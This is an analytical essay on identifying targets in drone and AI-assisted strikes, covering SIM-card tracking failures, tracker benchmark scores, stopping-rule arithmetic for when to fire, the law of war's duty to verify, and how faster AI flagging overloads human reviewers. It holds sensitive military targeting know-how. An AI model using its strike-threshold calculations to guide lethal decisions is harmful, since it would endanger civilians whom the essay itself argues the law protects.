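A phone can be easier to follow than a van because its signal carries a unique code. A secret US document published by The Intercept showed how a watchlist appeared on the terminals of staff conducting drone operations, with the codes of handsets and SIM cards linked to named people. Staff can lose the target while still tracking the signal if the code no longer corresponds to the named person, for example because someone else is carrying the phone.

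The fullest first-hand description of such failures comes from a former drone operator for the US Joint Special Operations Command, who spoke anonymously to The Intercept (2014). He said that some targets had as many as 16 SIM cards associated with them, and that others lent their phones to relatives or friends without knowing they were being tracked. He also said that some Taliban leaders took the SIM cards from everyone at a meeting, mixed them in a bag and handed them out again.

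If six men do that at random, each has a 1 in 6 chance of leaving with his own card. A tracker would see six phones enter the house and six leave. According to The Intercept, US equipment could locate a phone to within 30 feet (about 9 metres). A more exact location would not have shown who was carrying it.

The operator also said that a strike required at least two sources of intelligence, but that both often came from data supplied by the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service. If both sources come from the same handset, they may confirm its location without adding evidence of who has it. A National Security Council spokeswoman replied that US assessments did not rest on a single piece of information. She would not say whether the US ever ordered strikes without human sources.

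He is one anonymous witness, and his account does not establish how often a strike went wrong because a phone had changed hands. Brandon Bryant, a former Air Force drone sensor operator who spoke under his own name, also described targets replacing phones and moving SIM cards between them. Civilians do this too. Human Rights Watch (2024) considers a phone an unreliable proxy for a person, partly because people in war zones change devices and numbers when networks fail. An opinion piece in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), summarising +972 Magazine's investigation of Israel's Lavender system, mentions a man marked as a target because he had inherited a phone number.

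Human Rights Watch adds that neither of the common ways of locating a phone, by mast signals or by its own GPS data, is accurate enough on its own for a precision attack. Uncertainty about where the phone is adds to uncertainty about who has it. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) describes an Israeli system, "Where's Daddy?", that reports when a marked man's phone arrives at a house. For example, if there is a 90% chance that the man has his phone with him, a 90% chance that such a system has identified the right house, and an 80% chance that he is still there when the weapon lands, the chance that all three are true is about 65%, assuming they are independent.

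An intercepted call can restore the link between a phone and the target if a listener recognises his voice, but it only confirms that he has the phone at that moment. If he then hands it to his son, the crew need new evidence, even though the signal has not moved.

### How well trackers do on drone video

Researchers test trackers on clips in which people have marked and numbered every object. An identity switch occurs when the software changes the number it gives an object, either to a new number or to one that belonged to something else. Each counts as one switch, although only the second transfers an old identification to a different object.

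The IDF1 score measures how consistently the software keeps the right number on each object, and also penalises missed and false detections. Suppose a van is in view for 1,000 frames and the software always finds it, but changes its number once. IDF1 is 50% if the change comes halfway through and 95% if it comes after 950 frames. In both cases, a crew about to fire in the last frame would have lost the original number.

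HOTA, another common score, combines how well the software finds objects with how well it links them over time. Both scores run from 0 to 100%.

The table gives selected results from three very different benchmarks, with ByteTrack, a widely used tracker, as a common reference. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Smooth-Motion Assumptions*, filmed the newest, DynUAV, from a small drone that deliberately turned, zoomed and changed speed. The older UAVDT and VisDrone consist mostly of footage from drones hovering or cruising slowly. According to *DMTrack* (2025), UAVDT contains cars, trucks and buses, while VisDrone also covers pedestrians, bicycles and other classes.

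| Benchmark | Reported by | Tracker | IDF1 | HOTA | Identity switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAVDT | Chou and colleagues | Their own | 37.9% | 31.0% | 172 |
| UAVDT | Chou and colleagues | ByteTrack | 36.6% | 29.8% | 139 |
| UAVDT | Shan and Zhang | DroneMOT | 69.6% | Not given | 129 |
| UAVDT | Shan and Zhang | ByteTrack | 59.1% | Not given | 296 |
| VisDrone | Shan and Zhang | JitTrack | 53.1% | Not given | 907 |
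| VisDrone | Shan and Zhang | ByteTrack | 40.8% | Not given | 1,590 |
| DynUAV | Ye and colleagues | TrackTrack | 74.8% | 62.7% | 256 |
| DynUAV | Ye and colleagues | ByteTrack | 60.8% | 53.6% | 3,136 |

ByteTrack scores 59.1% on UAVDT in one paper and 36.6% in another, probably because the detectors and test settings differed. That gap is larger than the gap between most of the trackers within either paper. It is therefore hard to predict from a single published score how a tracker would perform with another detector or camera.

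Tracking software cannot follow an object that the detector misses. *HDST-GNN* (2026) reports an IDF1 of 97.2% for a tracker given perfect detections. That tracker made 81% fewer identity switches than SORT, a simpler tracker, when detections were perfect, but only 49% fewer when they were realistically noisy. A low count of identity switches does not by itself show that a tracker works well because, as Shan and Zhang warn, software that misses more objects has fewer chances to confuse them.

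The UAVDT results allow a rough comparison with the loss rate. The error counts in Shan and Zhang's paper imply that the test clips contain about 341,000 marked vehicle positions. At 30 frames a second, that is 189 minutes of screen time, added up across all vehicles. DroneMOT made 129 switches, or about 0.7 per vehicle per minute, and missed a third of the positions. If switches came at a constant rate, half of the vehicles would lose their original number within about a minute.

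That figure is not an estimate for a military crew, who can point the camera at one van and correct the software. The software in these tests follows every vehicle in the picture, including tiny ones at the edge, and the switches probably cluster on the hardest cases. Shan and Zhang's flight test came closer to a crew's task, because their drone had to follow one target while a distractor walked back and forth across it. The drone succeeded in nine of ten flights with their software and in none of ten with the tracker they had started from.

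Trackers still have difficulty when vehicles pass under bridges. Chou and colleagues tested six trackers on two short videos of this, each with three vehicles. In the second video, only two trackers kept the same number for each vehicle. ByteTrack, which had made the fewest switches in their main test, changed all three numbers. Six vehicles are too few to rank the trackers, but Ye and colleagues found a similar weakness in longer footage, where trackers failed mainly when targets were out of sight for long periods or the viewpoint changed drastically. Software that compensated for the camera's movement cut TrackTrack's switches from 439 to 256.

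Benchmark clips are also short. They average 417 frames in VisDrone, 815 in UAVDT and 1,828 in DynUAV, which at 30 frames a second would be 14, 27 and 61 seconds. That may be enough to test the lock-on software that guides some attack drones in Ukraine through their last seconds of flight, but it is much too short to show what happens during a ten-minute identity check or a forty-minute wait for approval.

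The conditions also differ from military ones. Ye and colleagues flew at 80 to 120 metres and included night scenes, but avoided extreme weather for safety. These benchmarks don't test whether a second drone can take over tracking the same van when the first one leaves, or whether a crew can find the van again in a city after ten minutes. They also don't record who is inside a vehicle, so a tracker could score 100% on a clip in which the commander gets out at a petrol station and someone else drives away.

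## When to stop checking, by arithmetic and by law

At some point the crew must stop checking and either strike or let the van go. If they assign a value to each outcome, they can calculate when to stop. The law of war also limits how soon they may stop, but it imposes duties rather than assigning a value to mistakes.

Suppose a correct strike is worth 1, a wrong strike costs C, and holding fire counts as 0. The harm the commander would do if he got away is already part of the 1, which measures the gain from striking him over letting him go. If p is the probability that the crew have the right man, the average value of a strike is:

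p − C(1 − p)

This is above zero when:

p > C / (1 + C)

An officer who thinks a wrong strike is as bad as a correct one is good (C = 1) should require more than 50% certainty. If he thinks it is nine times as bad (C = 9), he should require 90%. By the same formula, an officer who is content with 95% is acting as if C were 19.

The threshold shows only whether striking now is better than dropping the case. Even when the crew are above it, waiting may be better than striking now.

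### Two minutes or ten

Suppose software flags 100 moving vehicles, 70 of which are real targets, and crews lose track of vehicles at a rate of 0.05 per minute. A two-minute check passes 80% of the real targets and 20% of the others. A ten-minute check passes 95% of the real targets and 10% of the others. The crews strike every vehicle that passes, provided they are still tracking it. By the survival formula, they will still be tracking 90% of the vehicles after two minutes and 61% after ten.

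| Per 100 flags | Strike at once | Two-minute check | Ten-minute check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real targets that pass | 70 | 56 | 66.5 |
| Others that pass | 30 | 6 | 3 |
| Correct strikes | 70 | 50.7 | 40.3 |
| Wrong strikes | 30 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| Share of strikes that are correct | 70% | 90% | 96% |

The longer check rejects 3.5 real targets, compared with 14 for the shorter one. But the crews lose 26 real targets that would have passed the longer check, compared with 5 for the shorter one. The longer check therefore results in 10.3 fewer correct strikes and 3.6 fewer wrong ones, so it is better if C is above 10.3 / 3.6, or about 2.9.

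At C = 2, the threshold is 67%, and the crews are already 70% sure of each vehicle, so striking at once is better than dropping every case. Striking at once scores 10 points per 100 flags (70 − 2 × 30), but the two-minute check scores about 40, so an officer who knew only the threshold would fire too early.

The best choice also depends on the loss rate. The next table uses the same two checks and includes the earlier rates for open roads (0.02) and dense streets (0.3). If C is above about 22, the crews should hold fire in every case, because even the ten-minute check leaves too much doubt.

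| Loss rate per minute | Strike at once | Two-minute check | Ten-minute check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | C below 0.6 | Never best | C from 0.6 to 22 |
| 0.05 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 2.9 | C from 2.9 to 22 |
| 0.1 | C below 1.0 | C from 1.0 to 5.6 | C from 5.6 to 22 |
| 0.3 | C below 1.5 | C from 1.5 to 8.7 | C from 8.7 to 22 |

On an open road, an officer would have reason to skip the longer check only if he thought a wrong strike was less bad than a correct one is good. In dense streets, he would need a C of almost 9 to prefer the longer check to the shorter one.

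In these figures, a lost target is never found again. If the crews find a quarter of their lost vehicles again and finish the check with the same error rates, the longer check is better once C exceeds 1.5. If they find half of them again, the longer check yields slightly more correct strikes than the shorter one (53.4 against 53.3) and fewer wrong ones (2.4 against 5.7), so it is better whatever the value of C. A commander who comes home to the same house every night is much easier to find again than one who is leaving the country, so the crew can take longer to check him.

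Unnoticed losses have the opposite effect. Suppose one loss in ten is a swap of vehicles like the one under the bridge, and the check misses it, so the crew strikes the wrong vehicle. Wrong strikes rise to 6.0 with the shorter check and 4.6 with the longer one, and the extra eight minutes are worthwhile only if C exceeds about 7. A crew that can reconfirm the link between the man and the van just before firing avoids most of these additional wrong strikes.

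### Deciding minute by minute

A real crew can look at the evidence each minute and decide whether to keep checking, instead of choosing between two fixed checks. Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem. In Wald's test, the evidence thresholds for stopping stay the same throughout because nothing cuts the test short.

Frazier and Yu, in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, added a deadline that arrives at a random time, to model how people and animals make quick decisions. Their observer sees a series of clues and must say which of two sources is producing them. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, a small amount for each step of delay, and a separate amount for missing the deadline. The best policy is to keep watching while the probability that a given source is the right one stays within a band around 50%, and to answer when it leaves the band. Frazier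 and Yu prove that the band never widens if the deadline becomes more likely to arrive soon the longer the observer waits.

In the simulations, each clue pointed the right way only 55% of the time. With a deadline around the fortieth clue, the band narrowed smoothly and then closed, so the observer needed less and less certainty to decide. The band narrowed earlier when she was less sure when the deadline would fall.

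With a constant loss rate and no fixed end, the required certainty doesn't fall. A crew who are 85% sure after ten minutes face the same risk in the next minute as a crew who are 85% sure after one, so they should make the same choice. Frazier and Yu also state that the band must eventually close if the deadline is certain to arrive some day, but their proof relies on the chance of reaching the deadline at the next step rising towards 100%. With a constant loss rate, that chance stays the same.

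The tunnel is a different case because the risk of losing the van is high for a minute and then drops. Frazier and Yu's theorem excludes deadlines of this kind. As the van approaches the tunnel, further waiting becomes less valuable and the crew should accept less certainty. If they are still tracking the van on the far side, they can require more certainty again.

Frazier and Yu assume that missing the deadline is at least half as bad as a wrong answer, which doesn't suit targeting. They assume this because otherwise an unsure observer might prefer to let the time run out, and the band might widen. But if C is 9, losing the commander is only a ninth as bad as killing a shopkeeper. An unsure crew can let the van go and never have to guess, so the certainty they require shouldn't fall towards 50%.

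In *Grab It Before It's Gone* (2025), Campbell, Gaitsgori and colleagues solve a problem closer to the crew's. An observer watches a noisy signal from a reward that may be good or bad, and can claim the reward only before it disappears. Their work builds on the "hiring problem" in Ekström and Wang's *Stopping problems with an unknown state* (2022). In that problem, a company interviews a candidate who may accept another offer, and good candidates may get offers sooner than bad ones.

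Real targets may also disappear sooner than other people, because they are trying to hide. If they do, the van's continued presence is evidence that it is not the commander's. Suppose the loss rate is 0.1 per minute for real targets and 0.02 for everyone else. After ten minutes, the crews still have 37% of the real targets and 82% of the others. If a van was 70% likely to be the commander's at the start and is still in view, the probability has dropped to 51%, before counting what the camera has shown.

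In three examples where good rewards vanish sooner, Campbell and colleagues found that the required probability rises for most of the period and then drops steeply near the end. Their probability does not account for the reward still being there. When the observer accounts for this, the paper's results imply that the required certainty never rises in these examples. It equals C/(1 + C) at the last moment and is higher before then, because the observer can still learn by waiting. A crew facing a fixed end, such as a drone running out of fuel, should therefore start with a demanding standard and relax it, but never below C/(1 + C).

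### Acting on unreliable tips

The operations research paper *When is Information Sufficient for Action?* (Atkinson, Kress and Lange, 2016) models the same choice for raids, with the American search for Osama bin Laden as its motivating case. In the model, a target hides in one of several places and does not move. Informants send tips at random intervals, some of them wrong, and the searcher must choose when to raid. If the searcher waits too long, the target carries out an attack or disappears.

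When there are two possible places, the searcher should raid as soon as the likelier one reaches a fixed probability. That probability is lower if the attack would do more damage or is likely to come sooner. It is higher if the informants are more reliable, because the next tip is then worth waiting for, although reliable tips also make the searcher sure sooner.

When the target could be in more than two places, the searcher can't decide when to raid from a single probability threshold. In one example with four houses, he should raid when the likeliest has a 31.6% chance of holding the target and the next two have 24.6% each. He should wait when two houses are tied at 36.6%, even though the leading probability is higher, because the next tip may separate them. Atkinson and colleagues also show that the gap between the top two probabilities is not enough by itself to decide. Similarly, a drone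 crew needs to know how many other vans could be the commander's, as well as how likely this one is.

A simple rule performed well in tests. The searcher compares raiding now with waiting for one more tip, and repeats the comparison after each tip. Across 84,000 scenarios with three places, the rule's losses averaged less than 1% more than those of the best possible policy. It did worst when attacks would do little damage and were unlikely to come soon, because waiting for several more tips could then be worthwhile even if waiting for only one was not.

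The percentages in these examples are low because of the losses assigned to each outcome. In the case with four houses, the loss from raiding the wrong house is only 1.25 times the loss from the attack the raid might have prevented, and the searcher cannot give up the search. Other values give a more extreme result. Suppose there are three houses, a wrong raid counts as a loss of 1, an attack counts as a loss of 1.5, and there is a 50% chance that the attack comes before the next tip. Waiting then has an expected loss of at least 0.75, while raiding a house at random has an expected loss of 0.67, because it hits the wrong house two times in three. The best policy is therefore to raid without any evidence.

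### Numbers that armed forces have not published

In the model by Atkinson and colleagues, as in the other models, the searcher knows every number in the calculation. A targeting staff would know few of them. They would need the share of flags that are real, the loss rate in that terrain, and the chance of finding a lost target again. They would also need to know how often a check of a given length passes real targets, how often it passes other people, and how often crews follow the wrong vehicle without noticing. No armed force has published field measurements of any of these for AI flags. The figures for the two-minute and ten-minute checks are invented to illustrate the calculation.

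A force can measure some of the inputs, such as the loss rate. It could also test its checks by including vehicles of known identity in exercises. How often real targets escape compared with other people would be harder to learn, because the force rarely finds out who was in a van that got away.

Unlike the other quantities, C cannot be measured, so somebody has to decide how bad a wrong strike is. Many lawyers would call the question itself improper.

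### What the law requires

The main treaty is the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to it, but they are bound by its rules that have become customary law, which arises from the general practice of states. Lawyers disagree about which rules those are.

Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to "do everything feasible to verify" that the targets are military objectives and are neither civilian nor under special protection, as hospitals are. This duty therefore covers both the commander who sets up the process and the officer who approves the strike.

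Under the doubt rule in Article 50(1), an attacker must treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether he is one. Article 52(3) sets a similar presumption for places that normally have a civilian use, such as houses and schools.

Article 57(2)(b) requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one or has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If the crew see the driver get out and he is plainly someone else, they must hold fire even if a general approved the strike a minute earlier. An ambiguous event, such as the van passing under the bridge beside another grey van, makes the identification less certain without making it apparent that the target is wrong. Article 57(2)(b) may not by itself require the crew to cancel in that case, but they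 have a new doubt to resolve under the other two rules.

The Protocol does not define "feasible". When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it took the word to mean practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Other states use much the same wording. In 2000, a committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the international war crimes tribunal called the duty "high but not absolute". It said commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and use the technical means they have, but have some discretion over how they do this.

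None of these texts gives a percentage. The British declaration applies the doubt rule only to "substantial doubt" that remains after the attacker has assessed the information. American troops who invaded Iraq in 2003 carried a card defining positive identification as "a reasonable certainty" that the target was a legitimate military target. An attacker who makes a reasonable mistake does not necessarily break the law, so investigators look at what he knew and whether he was right to rely on it. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas's CNN report on the 2026 war with Iran, quotes Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, on the strike that hit a school. Corn said investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence, including any AI output. An officer can hardly judge that without knowing how often the system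 is wrong in similar conditions.

### The American change of 2023

For years the US Defense Department denied that its forces had to presume anyone a civilian. In the 2015 edition of its *Law of War Manual*, it quoted the Protocol's rules for cases of doubt, then declared that in customary law "no legal presumption of civilian status exists". *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a commentary in *Articles of War*, a blog on the law of armed conflict published at the West Point military academy, recounts this position.

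The US Department of Defense reversed this in July 2023. Under the revised Manual, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. Articles of War's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023) lists the two main changes as a rewritten section on assessing information and a new one on feasible precautions to verify a target. In its announcement, the department added that the law does not stop commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments of the information they have.

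Lawyers disagreed about how much had changed. Michael Meier, a senior Army lawyer, wrote that the presumption "already reflects U.S. practice". A later post in Articles of War's *2023 DOD Manual Revision* examined whether the doctrine he cited supported him. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, thought the revision significantly changed the department's reading of the law but left confusion about how to apply it.

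Part of the difficulty is that a presumption sets an officer's starting point but does little to settle how much evidence he needs to change his mind. An officer who presumes that the van's driver is a civilian could change his mind when he is 60% sure otherwise or wait until he is 95% sure, and in either case he would be following a presumption of sorts.

### The objection to pricing a wrong strike

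Under the calculation, the more important a target is, the less certainty an attack requires. Suppose an officer normally sets C at 9 and requires 90% certainty. For a man ten times as valuable, a wrong strike is only 0.9 times as bad as a correct one is good, and the threshold falls to 47%. By this calculation, the officer should then attack even when the person is slightly more likely to be someone else. The doubt rule makes no exception for important targets.

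The law allows an attacker to weigh military advantage against harm to civilians only when those civilians are near a military objective. He must first establish that the target is a military objective, and he cannot use the weighing to do so. Using a single C blurs this distinction because it treats the chance that the man is a shopkeeper as another harm to weigh against the gain.

The Protocol's duties apply to each attack separately, so a crew cannot meet them on average. The two-minute check produced about 51 correct strikes and 5 wrong ones. If the crew skipped a feasible check on one of those 5 vehicles, the 51 correct strikes would not excuse them.

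A defender of the arithmetic can reply that the law also accepts mistakes. It requires feasible checks and reasonable judgement, and a force that acts on less than certainty will sometimes kill the wrong person. Any standard below 100% implies a value of C, even if nobody states it. If staff who approve strikes at 80% would be ashamed to defend a C of 4, they have reason to reconsider their standard.

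That reply justifies doing the calculation, but not using it to decide how much certainty to require. A force could set the required certainty on legal grounds, forbid lowering it for valuable targets, and then calculate which checks reach it with the fewest lost targets. The calculation would still show that ten more minutes above the roof are wasted, or that eight more minutes on an open road add almost no risk of losing the target.

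### Does a likely escape excuse the next check?

Suppose the van has passed the two-minute check, so the crew are about 90% sure. Passing the ten-minute check would raise that to about 96%, but the crew have a one in three chance of losing the van in the extra eight minutes. Whether the law requires them to wait depends on what "feasible" means.

Those who think they may fire can point to the military considerations in the accepted definition of feasibility. They can argue that a check that lets the target escape defeats the purpose of the attack, so it isn't practicable for a commander. The US *Law of War Manual* supports this reading, because its factors for judging feasibility include the effect on the mission and the time required, as well as the likely benefit to civilians. The Pentagon's phrase "the speed of relevance" also supports it.

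The opposing argument is that the crew can carry out the check, since the drone is overhead and has fuel. Waiting endangers only the success of the attack, and the Red Cross warned in its 1987 commentary on the Protocol against judging feasibility by military success, because commanders could then neglect their duties to civilians. Almost any moving target may escape. If that risk made checking infeasible, the duty to verify would be weakest for people in vehicles, whom crews can easily confuse with one another.

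Both sides have to account for the Protocol's separation of the duty to check from the rule on doubt. A likely escape may make the next check infeasible, but it gives the crew no evidence about who is in the van. If they are 60% sure when time runs out, the doubt rule still favours letting the van go.

In the cases in between, such as the van at 90%, lawyers may disagree about whether there is reasonable certainty or substantial doubt, and neither the Protocol nor the Manual gives a figure to settle it. The most useful facts would be how much the next check usually adds to certainty and how often crews lose targets while making it. A lawyer who knew that the chance of loss on this road was 15% rather than one in three might well reach a different conclusion about what was feasible.

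### Haste of the attacker's own making

A target's attempt to escape is clearly one of the circumstances of an attack, but it is less clear that the attacker's own queue of flagged targets is one. Bo and Dorsey (2024), in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, put the word "need" in inverted commas when they refer to the need for speed, and write about the harm that speed does to civilians. An article in JUSTICE, the magazine of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, says the pace at which AI suggests targets can be seen as falling short of the duty to use all feasible means to avert harm to civilians.

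The arithmetic can make the two kinds of haste look alike. Suppose a reviewer is checking buildings, with the same 70% share of real targets and the same error rates. Buildings don't move, so the ten-minute check is better for any one of them. But if she has more flags than she can handle, an hour of two-minute checks leads to 16.8 correct strikes and 1.8 wrong ones, while an hour of ten-minute checks leads to 4.0 and 0.2. An officer who cared mainly about the number of correct strikes would choose the shorter check and accept about ten times as many wrong ones.

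Lawyers can argue that the queue should count as a circumstance because the law judges people by the situation they faced. A reviewer with two minutes per building did not choose her workload, and four minutes may have been impossible. Some of the flags may also mark weapons that will soon fire, so leaving them unreviewed could get people on her own side killed. The law also does not require a force to hire unlimited staff or leave its software idle.

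The contrary argument is that the duty to verify covers those who plan attacks as well as those who approve them, and planners chose how many flags to generate, how many reviewers to employ and how many strikes to aim for. They had more time, because a flag creates no obligation to strike. If a queue that the force itself created could lower the standard, an army could reduce its legal duties by buying faster software, or by dismissing the people who check for civilian harm, as the Pentagon has since done with some of its staff. According to the 1987 commentary, attackers should also take identification measures in good time, which points to preparation before the last few minutes.

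Lyngaas reports that the law sets no explicit limits on where armed forces may use AI in the kill chain. He also quotes Erik Kurilla, the general who led the US bombing of Iran in 2025, on a system that could attack more than a thousand targets every 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. This shows that the command had designed the pace, but not how long anyone spent on each target, since many teams may have worked at once.

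Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini argue in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that time pressure combines with the limits of human attention and software that users can't see into to push human judgement aside. If they are right, a reviewer's formal approval does little to show that the force took every feasible precaution.

The case against treating the queue of waiting targets as a reason to cut a check short is stronger when delay would only reduce the number of strikes per day. If a building will still be there tomorrow, the strike can wait, and the check is feasible in the ordinary sense of the word. The case is weaker when the flagged object is a launcher about to fire, because the launcher is dangerous however long the queue is.

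The attacker can also be partly responsible for the pressure to strike before a target escapes. If the van reaches the tunnel because staff spent ten minutes looking for a missing planning document, or because the force sent only one of its three drones, the crew at the screen still has no time left. Those earlier choices raise the same legal question as the queue, and it concerns the commander more than the crew.

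## How faster flagging shortens review and what that does to errors

When software flags possible targets faster than people can check them, a queue forms. Officials have given some figures for how much time the software saves, but few for how saving that time affects mistakes.

In October 2021, Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led AI-enabled targeting at the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, described a test in which analysts looked for possible targets, first unaided and then with an algorithm showing them where to look. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the job took more than 320 minutes unaided and about an hour with the algorithm, because an analyst no longer had to search 700 square kilometres.

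Accuracy also improved. The algorithm alone scored 44%, analysts alone about 85%, and analysts guided by the algorithm more than 95%. The magazine calls these figures "precision", which normally means the share of detections that are correct. If so, 56 of every 100 objects the algorithm marked were false, and analysts who kept all 44 real ones must have rejected about 54 of the false ones to exceed 95%. But O'Callaghan spoke of "our capabilities to identify what to look for", which could mean the share of real objects that the team found. In that case, the figures leave out false alarms. The analysts had an hour, so the test doesn't show how well they would have done in ten minutes.

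Later claims about speed don't include error rates. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) says that the corps used Maven Smart System to cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100, and that 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The reduction in staff is also about a factor of 100, so the claim about time may be a claim about staffing. The paper also cites reporting that in the 2026 war with Iran the system brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

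Some of the time saved comes from reducing clerical work. In a video quoted by Lyngaas, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff used to work in "eight or nine systems" and moved detections between them by hand. Maven puts a possible target into a single workflow for military leaders to consider. Eliminating manual transfers need not reduce accuracy and may prevent copying errors.

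O'Callaghan said that AI allowed the corps "not only to conduct more targeting, but to conduct it quicker". If the corps does both, the people who check the flags must check more of them in less time.

### How the queue grows

Suppose a search that used to take 320 minutes now takes 60. A team can run it more than five times as often, so a reviewer who used to receive one flag an hour now receives 5.3. Each review takes her ten minutes on average, so she can handle six an hour, which seems to be enough.

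It isn't enough if flags arrive at random and some reviews take much longer than others. For the simplest model of such a queue, the average wait before a review begins is:

average wait = s × ρ / (1 − ρ)

Here s is the average length of a review and ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy. With five flags an hour she is busy five-sixths of the time, and the average wait is 10 × (5/6) / (1/6), or 50 minutes. The last two columns of the table apply the earlier loss rate of 0.05 per minute to targets that can move.

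| Flags per hour | Reviewer busy | Average wait | Still tracked when review begins | Still tracked when review ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 2 minutes | 94% | 63% |
| 3 | 50% | 10 minutes | 75% | 50% |
| 5 | 83% | 50 minutes | 38% | 25% |
| 5.5 | 92% | 110 minutes | 21% | 14% |
| 6 or more | All the time | Grows without limit | Falls towards zero | Falls towards zero |

At five flags an hour, the reviewer is idle for an average of ten minutes in every hour, yet flags wait 50 minutes. Flags come in clusters, and she can't use a quiet spell to check flags that haven't arrived. If every review took exactly ten minutes, the waits at 5 and 5.5 flags an hour would halve, to 25 and 55 minutes.

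The faster search in this example raises the average wait for review from 2 minutes to 80. For a parked rocket launcher, this is still an improvement, because the time from the start of the search to the start of the review falls from more than five hours to about two hours and twenty minutes. For a moving van, the 80-minute wait is worse than the hours of searching it replaces, because a crew must follow the van from when the software flags it until a reviewer is free, and no crew has to do that during the search.

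The last two columns assume that a sensor follows every waiting target and that the reviewer doesn't know which ones have gone. If staff deleted a flag as soon as they lost the target, the queue would be shorter and fewer of the remaining targets would be lost before review, but the targets whose flags were deleted would still be lost. The volume of flags therefore creates pressure to review quickly before a target escapes. The target's movements alone would not have caused that pressure, since a crew following a single van could have started the check at once.

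The reviewer can shorten the queue by shortening her reviews. At 5.5 flags an hour, cutting the average review from ten minutes to eight reduces the average wait from 110 minutes to 22. Cutting it again to six saves only about another 15 minutes. The temptation to hurry is therefore greatest when a reviewer is barely keeping up and a slightly shorter review reduces the wait most. A second reviewer working from the same queue would reduce the average wait to less than three minutes without shortening any reviews.

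In the two minutes she cuts, she might only have looked at the same picture again, or she might have made the phone call that would have cleared the driver. Queueing theory can't predict which parts of a check people drop, or whether they rely on the software instead. Researchers have studied these questions by putting volunteers under time limits.

### More objects in the same two minutes

In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025) kept the time fixed and varied the amount of work. Volunteers watched a simulated radar screen and labelled each moving object hostile or not. They could click on an object to see its speed, altitude, origin, weapons and other details, and were given a decision tree for classifying it from these details. Following the tree perfectly would catch 87% of the hostile objects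 and mislabel 4.6% of the harmless ones as hostile.

Volunteers took 9 to 15 seconds to classify an object. Each round lasted two minutes and contained 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects, so in the busiest rounds they had eight seconds for each. If they ran out of time, the computer labelled the remaining objects more or less at random.

The measured rates were within ten percentage points of a simple model's predictions. In the model, a volunteer classifies up to ten objects with the tree, at 12 seconds each, and the computer guesses the rest. Accuracy doesn't fall until there are more than ten objects. With 15 objects, the model's hit rate falls to 75% and its false-alarm rate rises to 20%.

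In the model, all the additional errors come from the computer's guesses, so they would occur even if overloaded people judged each object as carefully as before. The real volunteers may also have skipped steps, but the experiment is better evidence about unfinished work than about hurried judgement. It may understate the effect of overload, because Kaza and colleagues discarded the data of 10 of their 28 volunteers for completing less than 55% of the tasks.

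The results depend heavily on what happens to the objects nobody reaches. The first row below uses the coin toss for these five objects out of 15, and the other rows apply the same model with different rules.

| Rule for unfinished objects | Hostile objects labelled hostile | Harmless objects labelled hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 75% | 20% |
| Treat as harmless | 58% | 3% |
| Treat as hostile | 91% | 36% |

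A targeting staff has to decide what happens to flags that nobody has reviewed by the end of a shift. If flags lapse unless someone confirms them, an overloaded force mostly loses real targets. Overload mostly leads to wrong strikes when flags stand unless someone rejects them, and this can happen even if the reviewers make no bad decisions.

Kaza and colleagues also tested a rule for deciding which objects to send to a person. For each object, the software estimates the probability that it is hostile. It then compares the expected penalty for deciding itself with the expected penalty for leaving the decision to a person who already has a given number of objects to classify. The difference is the object's "referral index". The software sends the person the objects with the highest indices, and chooses how many to send by trying different numbers and finding which gives the lowest total penalty.

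In the experiment, the penalty was 8 points for a false alarm and 12 for a missed hostile object. Suppose the software estimates a 50% chance that an object is hostile. Its expected penalty is 4 points if it calls the object hostile and more if it calls it harmless. A person with a light load has an expected penalty of only about 1 point, so the software should refer the object to the person. If the software instead estimates a 95% chance, its expected penalty for calling the object hostile is 0.4 points. The person's is 1.5, because even a careful person misses 13% of hostile objects, so the software should classify the object itself.

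Fifteen other volunteers tried the rule, and 14 of them produced valid data. They worked with software that on its own caught 81% of hostile objects and raised false alarms on 18% of harmless ones. A "blind" rule sent them seven random objects from each batch of 30, or 84 over twelve rounds. The new rule sent them between 70 and 100 over twelve rounds, and rarely more than nine in a round. The penalty for errors was lower under the new rule, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. A force could therefore reduce errors by choosing better which cases its reviewers see, even if they see about as many as before.

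The rule would need changes before a targeting staff could use it. The software decides every case it doesn't refer, whereas US officials insist that people make all lethal decisions. The rule also weights a missed hostile object one and a half times as heavily as a false alarm, so C in the stopping calculation is 0.67 and the software needs only 40% certainty to call an object hostile. That threshold might be acceptable to a warship's crew under attack, but it is too low for hunting one man in a city.

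### When the machine answers first

The volunteers at the radar screen never saw the software's output, so they couldn't copy it, but military reviewers usually do see it. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), which Britain's defence laboratory funded, volunteers saw the output either at once or after a short delay.

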